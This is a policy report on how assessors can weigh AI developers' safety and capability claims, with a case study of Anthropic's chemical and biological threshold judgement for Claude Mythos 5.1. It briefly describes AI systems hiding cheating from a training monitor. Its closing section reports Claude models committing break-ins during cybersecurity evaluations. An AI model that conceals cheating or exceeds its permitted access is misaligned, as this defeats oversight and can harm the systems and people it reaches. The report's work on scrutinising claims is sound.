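Arguably, developers gain little by misleading assessors. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list several reasons for a developer to be open about the models it uses internally. Openness can reassure policymakers, board members and the developer's own safety staff, and it gives others a record to check later claims against. A company that identifies a worrying use early may also avoid a serious incident or an enforcement action. Customers soon discover what a released model can do, so a company that lies about it will have trouble getting people to believe its later claims.

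This argument is strongest for specific facts that outsiders can check, such as the DeepSeek score that CAISI reproduced. It is weaker for facts that a company leaves out, and for verdicts such as "very low risk", which a single test can seldom refute. It is weakest for internal models, because outsiders cannot try them. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could attract public or regulatory scrutiny by revealing that a model works with little human oversight. An assessor might therefore trust a company's benchmark scores but be warier of its account of how closely it supervises its internal agents, because the company benefits if that account is reassuring.

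Penalties may even lead companies to conceal more, although raising the cost of a failed cover-up gives them more reason to publish. Suppose a company discovers an incident that outsiders don't know about. Publishing it would cost $50 million in lost business, and a cover-up would cost $400 million if it came to light. Hiding the incident is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 12.5%. Doubling the cost of a failed cover-up lowers that threshold to about 6%.

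Suppose instead that the regulator fines the company $100 million for the incident itself, however it comes to light. Publishing then costs $150 million and a failed cover-up costs $500 million, so hiding the incident is cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 30%. Penalizing companies for what they admit therefore weakens the incentive to disclose that penalties for lying create.

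The Federal Trade Commission's investigation could discourage AI developers from disclosing safety incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published accounts of such incidents in the months before the subpoenas became public. Other developers may conclude that publishing such accounts invites investigation, even though nobody has shown that the commission chose the two companies because of what they published.

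*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes a similar problem in training AI systems, where penalties can favour concealed cheating if a monitor misses enough of it, and rewards for honest reports can help. American aviation has rewarded honest reports since the 1970s, usually by waiving the penalty for pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential system run by NASA. A similar rule for AI developers could waive the penalty for an accidental incident that a company reports promptly, but keep the penalty for a false account. Some careless companies would escape punishment, but assessors would probably hear about more incidents.

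## How an assessor can read and weigh a company's claims

Assessors cannot change what developers gain or lose by speaking, but they can read developers' statements in a way that reduces the resulting error. One workable procedure is to split the claim into parts, record who made it and for whom, list what is missing, check any outside test, compare what different audiences heard, and then redo the estimate without the company's evidence.

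### Splitting the claim

A sentence such as "this model poses little risk" can contain four claims, and different people are able to check them.

| Part | Question | Who can usually check it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | What can the model do with its safeguards off? | The developer, or a tester with special access |
| Uniqueness | Can other available models do the same? | Anyone who can use the other models |
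| Safeguards | How often do the protections stop a determined user? | Outsiders in part, by attacking the public product |
| Consequence | How much harm would follow? | Specialists in the field, who may not need the model at all |

Splitting also shows when a company has changed its argument but kept its conclusion. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post from August 2025, describes such a change. Until about May 2025, companies argued that their models lacked dangerous abilities in biology. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were saying that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, and that their protections would prevent it. The safety case then depended on how well filters caught dangerous answers and how well the companies guarded their models against theft, so an assessor needed to check those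 instead of biology scores.

An assessor cannot split some verdicts into parts, because the developer has not said which part it relies on. The assessor should then record that the basis is unclear and not choose one for the developer.

### Recording the speaker, the audience and the version

Next, the assessor writes down who made the claim, who its intended audience was, and what the speaker gains if people believe it. These facts determine how much the claim should change the assessor's estimate before anyone has tested it. An assessor may mistake a motive for a refutation and stop there.

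An assessor should weigh critics' claims in the same way. In a public statement the day before Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, more than 1,000 signatories criticised the company for the risks it was taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported this in *AISN #86*, under a headline describing Anthropic as "accused of recklessness". *AISN* is the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which had led the statement. They disclosed the connection, and it does not make the criticism wrong, but an assessor should not count the statement and the newsletter as two independent sources.

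The record should also include the document's date and version. In a copy of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 saved in June 2026, Anthropic called alignment risk, the risk that a model itself acts harmfully against its developer's wishes, "low". In a copy saved in July, Anthropic called it "very low". In September, Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it now rated the risk "low rather than very low" because of recent incidents. A reader with only the June copy would have seen no change, although the rating had gone up since July.

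### Asking what is missing

For biology and chemistry tests, assessors have a ready-made checklist. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society and arrived at 28 criteria for reporting a test. The criteria cover the threat the test is about, how its makers built and graded it, how testers drew out the model's ability, the results, the comparison with people, and the developer's interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for partial compliance. Five of the details are useful for almost any safety claim:

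| Detail | What the developer should state | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error margins | The uncertainty of the score and the number of test runs | Chance looks like a difference between models |
| Effort | Prompts, tools, attempts and computing time | A weak test looks like a weak model |
| Human baseline | Who the people were, how they scored and how their test differed | Nobody can tell whether 60% is a beginner's score or an expert's |
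| Safeguards | Which protections were active | Refusals look like ignorance |
| Meaning of the score | Which results would show that the ability is present or absent, and whether the developer decided this in advance | Any result can seem reassuring |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the last row with an invented test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. Multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% very probably lacks an expert's skill. A model that scores higher may or may not have that skill and needs more testing. A developer who commits to this interpretation before running the test cannot later decide that a score of 75% is also reassuring.

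Reed and colleagues used the checklist to score the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, because some on the list are alternatives (a test has either human or automatic graders, for instance). Together, the three reports met 16 of these at least in part, including eight in full, and met none of the other seven. The accounts of individual tests scored much lower. OpenAI's account of one laboratory-protocol test met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, at least in part, and its account of another biology test met 8 of 22. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best in Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

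The difference between the combined score and the individual ones suggests that secrecy explains only some of the omissions. If one company can publish its error margins or human baseline without helping terrorists, its competitors probably can too. The seven criteria that no company met are harder to interpret, because they include disclosing full details of elicitation, which could help an attacker or a rival.

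All three scorers had also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledged that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their judgements. They tried to limit the problem by having two people score most tests separately, settling disagreements as a group and sending the results to the companies for comment. The three reports came out before the checklist existed, so no company could have followed it.

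STREAM measures reporting, so a high score on the checklist is not evidence that a model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues say that a developer could comply by fully describing a badly flawed test. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present completeness scores of this kind as proof of good testing, which they call "safetywashing". A low score is not always a bad sign, because STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details if an independent body has seen them and says so in the report. An assessor should give credit for that.

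The STREAM checklist also covers only benchmarks, not trials with people or open-ended probing by experts. Benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's published tests of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. An assessor can therefore use STREAM to examine most of Google DeepMind's tests but less than half of Anthropic's.

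Most models come with very little safety information for an assessor to score. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. About 75% had some safety information, but this was often only a general disclaimer that the model may produce harmful content, unsupported by any test. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

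### Checking how independent an outside test was

Companies describe very different review arrangements as "external". In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), reviewers found that more companies were using outside evaluators but that these reviews were "far from independent". An assessor can find most of the problems by asking three questions.

**Who paid the tester?** A tester that depends on developers for its income has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body. A tester would then not depend on the company it was testing, but it would still depend on the industry, and developers share an interest in mild findings even though they also have competing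 interests.

**Which version was tested?** Developers adjust models until shortly before release, so a tester may examine a version that customers never use. The difference can matter: in the UK government's tests of Mythos, a newer version did twice as well on the same attack. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that the final rounds of testing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same version that Anthropic released.

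**Who could veto publication?** Suppose outsiders write ten favourable reviews and ten critical ones, and companies block half of the critical ones. Readers will see 15 reviews, two-thirds of them favourable, even though every review may be honest. Anthropic's right to block METR's review therefore matters, even though Anthropic did not use it.

An assessor could apply these questions to SecureBio's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions for eight days in April 2026, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. The later version scored 52% on SecureBio's virology test, higher than every human expert who had taken it. Three biologists with doctorates also spent about 22 hours questioning the models. With the filter off, the evaluation came closer to measuring the model's full ability than an evaluation of the public product would have.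 But the model had still learned to refuse, and it refused so often on a set of protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the results. Some of the refusals contained much of the answer anyway. SecureBio did not systematically try to defeat the safeguards, so an assessor can cite the evaluation as evidence of what the model knows but not of whether the safeguards work. Before calling the evaluation independent, the assessor would also have to find out who paid for it and whether OpenAI could have stopped publication.

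An independent assessment can still be poor, because a tester with only the public product and a few days may miss abilities that the company's own staff would find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore defines a proper audit as one with "deep, secure access to non-public information", and sets out several levels of assurance. But the company grants that access, so a tester who will need it again has a reason to soften criticism, whoever pays for the work. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, presents outside assessment as something developers can use "where appropriate" to confirm their claims or build confidence in them. An assessor also needs tests that could prove the claims wrong, including when the developer does not consider testing appropriate.

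### Comparing what different audiences hear

Investors and regulators punish different misstatements, so a claim that a company makes consistently to both is more credible than one it makes only to an audience that wants to hear it. The assessor should therefore compare the system card with the launch announcement, the securities filings and any public report to a regulator.

Comparing successive documents for the same audience also helps. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that models were scoring so close to the top of one set of biology tests that it no longer considered the set a valid way to rule out danger. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* points out that Anthropic's report on Claude 4 neither repeated nor acknowledged this statement, and simply stated that its models were below the threshold.

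A company's statements can differ without contradicting each other. A model can be excellent at analysing genetic data, as the company advertises, and still give poor guidance on making a weapon. Definitions also change between documents, and some reports to regulators are confidential, so the assessor may not have every document needed for the comparison.

### Redoing the estimate without company evidence

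Finally, the assessor removes everything that came from the company and sees what is left. Suppose five studies estimate the chance that a model could guide a beginner through a dangerous task. The two company studies give estimates of 70% and 60%, and the three outside studies give 40%, 35% and 45%.

average of all five = (70 + 60 + 40 + 35 + 45) ÷ 5 = 50%

average of the outside estimates = (40 + 35 + 45) ÷ 3 = 40%

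An assessor should publish its estimates with and without the companies' own studies and explain why they differ. For example, it could write, "We estimate 50%, or 40% without the companies' own studies, which gave the model more attempts at each task."

The 10-point gap measures how far the conclusion depends on the companies. It has two ingredients:

gap = companies' share of the evidence × (company average − outside average) = 2/5 × (65 − 40) = 10

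A small gap can therefore mean either that companies and outsiders agree or that the companies supplied little of the evidence. If the companies had supplied just one of ten estimates, at 65%, the gap would have been 2.5 points, even though they and the outsiders would have disagreed just as much.

The gap does not show which figure is right. The truth may be nearer 65% if the outsiders had a week with a model that kept refusing, or nearer 40% if the companies published only their most impressive results. An assessor has to look at how each study was done to decide, which is why this step comes last.

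The calculation also goes wrong if an "outside" estimate is based on the company's own evidence. Suppose the 45% estimate was based on the companies' published scores, without any new tests. It then belongs with the companies' estimates, which leaves an outside average of 37.5% and a gap of 12.5 points. When only the company has tested a model, the assessor should say that there is no outside figure.

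### Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced in its system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". CB-2 is Anthropic's name for the ability to stand in for the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. (CB-1 is the ability to help people with basic training make a known one.)

The claim that the model is below CB-2 is about its ability. Anthropic's reasons are that the model has few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor technical calibration, and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic also restricted the model's help with sensitive biology, so a reader who doubts the claim about ability can still ask whether the safeguards are enough. Anthropic had recently updated its threshold for novel weapons, a policy change listed in its August *Risk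 Report* (2026), so "below CB-2" may not mean the same thing in cards from before and after the change.

**Speaker and audience.** The card accompanied a product launch, 11 weeks before a share offering that raised more than $81 billion. Customers, investors and regulators could read it. Anthropic gained from a reassuring answer, though it presumably lost some business with biologists because of the extra restrictions.

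Anthropic published a good deal, including scoring rubrics, human baselines for some tests and the score it would consider notable. The card is less clear about which version of the model it tested. Anthropic writes in one passage that it ran all the evaluations in the chapter on the final version, but in a later one that several scores came from an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse, and that the experts generally used this version too. Testing without refusals makes sense, but Anthropic adds that some of the faults the experts found, such as overconfident plans and guessed figures, may be worse in that version. Anthropic bases its claim partly on those faults, and the released model could be a somewhat better assistant than the one the experts judged.

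The small number of experts is another weak point. Three chemists rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading specialist. Two gave it a 3, which means it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and one gave it a 0. If three randomly chosen chemists all give less than 4, the share of all chemists who would give a 4 could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. If ten did, the limit would be about 26%.

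One exercise is evidence against the claim. Five teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in using AI models, planned how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. The biologists were plant disease experts on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with its partner in the exercise, Frontier Design Group, that generalists using the model largely made up for their lack of expertise. That is close to what CB-2 is supposed to detect, though the task was defensive and the experts were ordinary specialists rather than world-leading ones.

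**Outside tests.** Anthropic ran most of its tests itself. Frontier Design Group and Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, helped with others, but Anthropic reported the results in its own card. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, found no sign that anyone outside Anthropic had independently assessed the model's chemical and biological abilities before release, although Anthropic had given outsiders a version to examine for other risks. The reviewers called the lack of independent assessment "highly concerning" but agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2.

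The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in Dyno's test, in which models and people design RNA sequences. People could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the resources. At the wages they quote, $150 to $250 an hour, a person's time costs $300 to $750, six to fifteen times as much as the tokens, though this leaves out the cost of the model's processor. On either estimate, the model had fewer resources than people did and might have done better with a larger budget.

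**What the company tells other audiences.** In the same card, Anthropic advertises that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its internal and partner tests in the life sciences, including protein design and organic chemistry. The two statements are compatible if the model is strong at well-defined problems but weak at choosing which problem to tackle, which fits the experts' comments. However, Anthropic's virology scores don't reliably show small differences between models. Mythos 5 outscored Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55 on a new version of the test, but Opus 5 led by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version.

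Without Anthropic's own evidence, almost nothing supports its claim that Mythos 5.1 falls below CB-2. The LessWrong reviewers agreed with the claim, but they worked from Anthropic's published results, so their agreement is not independent evidence. SecureBio's findings concern a competitor's model and come mostly from tests of knowledge, which is not what Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 lacks. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model below CB-2 as well, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. The second judgement therefore relies partly on the first, and if the first was wrong, the second probably is too.

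An assessor could fairly write: "Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace a leading weapons specialist. Reviewers of its published evidence agree. The evidence comes from Anthropic and a few experts, and we know of no independent test." The claim is probably true, because the experts described specific, serious errors, such as quantities wrong by a factor of ten. But it deserves much less confidence than the phrase "does not cross" suggests.

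### How existing assessments and other panels handle this

Assessors of AI already do some of this labelling. Bengio and colleagues use asterisks in their reference list and sometimes name company sources in the text, as when they attribute evidence of AI-assisted cyberattacks to "security analyses by AI companies". But they don't do this consistently. In the same list of key developments, they write that "pre-deployment testing" could not rule out help with biological weapons, without saying who did the testing.

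The Future of Life Institute grades companies rather than evidence. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with solid tests of its models' research skills and capacity for scheming, but finds that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Such a grade is useful background, but a company with good practices can still make an unsound claim.

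Older scientific panels have firmer rules. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies substances by whether they cause cancer, relies on publicly available studies. It lets experts with a conflict of interest attend as "invited specialists", who can share their knowledge but cannot draft the text on cancer data or take part in the classification. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change accepts unreviewed reports, including those from industry, but its authors must judge their quality and make copies available to reviewers. The climate panel's rule on sources would suit AI better, because an assessor who refused unreviewed sources would have to ignore nearly every system card. The cancer agency's rule on conflicts of interest would also be easy to apply to AI. A developer's engineer could explain a test to a panel but take no part in evaluating it.

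### Two shortcuts

Believing companies only when they admit danger is quicker than following the full procedure, but it overstates risk. Although such admissions often do harm the company that makes them, an assessor who accepts every alarm and ignores every denial will revise estimates upwards and never down. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous. A candid company whose verdicts are right 90% of the time, like the one in the earlier example, will call 26 models dangerous, and 18 of them will be. An assessor who takes the shortcut gives each of those 26 models a 69% chance of being dangerous and leaves each of the other 74 at 20%. The assessor therefore expects about 33 dangerous models when there are 20.

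An assessor who took the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card at its word would report a precautionary admission as a finding. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", meaning the ability to significantly help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Later in the card, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold" and that, to be on the safe side, it has treated earlier models as having the ability. It concludes only that the model "may" pass the threshold.

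The opposite shortcut is to disregard everything companies say. A reader who does this with the same 100 models gives each one a 20% chance of being dangerous. The reader correctly expects 20 dangerous models in total, but can't distinguish the 26 models the company flagged, 18 of which are dangerous, from the 74 it cleared, two of which are dangerous.

An assessor who followed this rule in July 2026 would have missed a real danger. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company found the first three break-ins by Claude models by searching its own test records after the Hugging Face breach. Outside assessors could not have searched those records. An assessor who ignored both companies would have known of the Hugging Face breach, but not whose models were responsible or that Claude models had done something similar.
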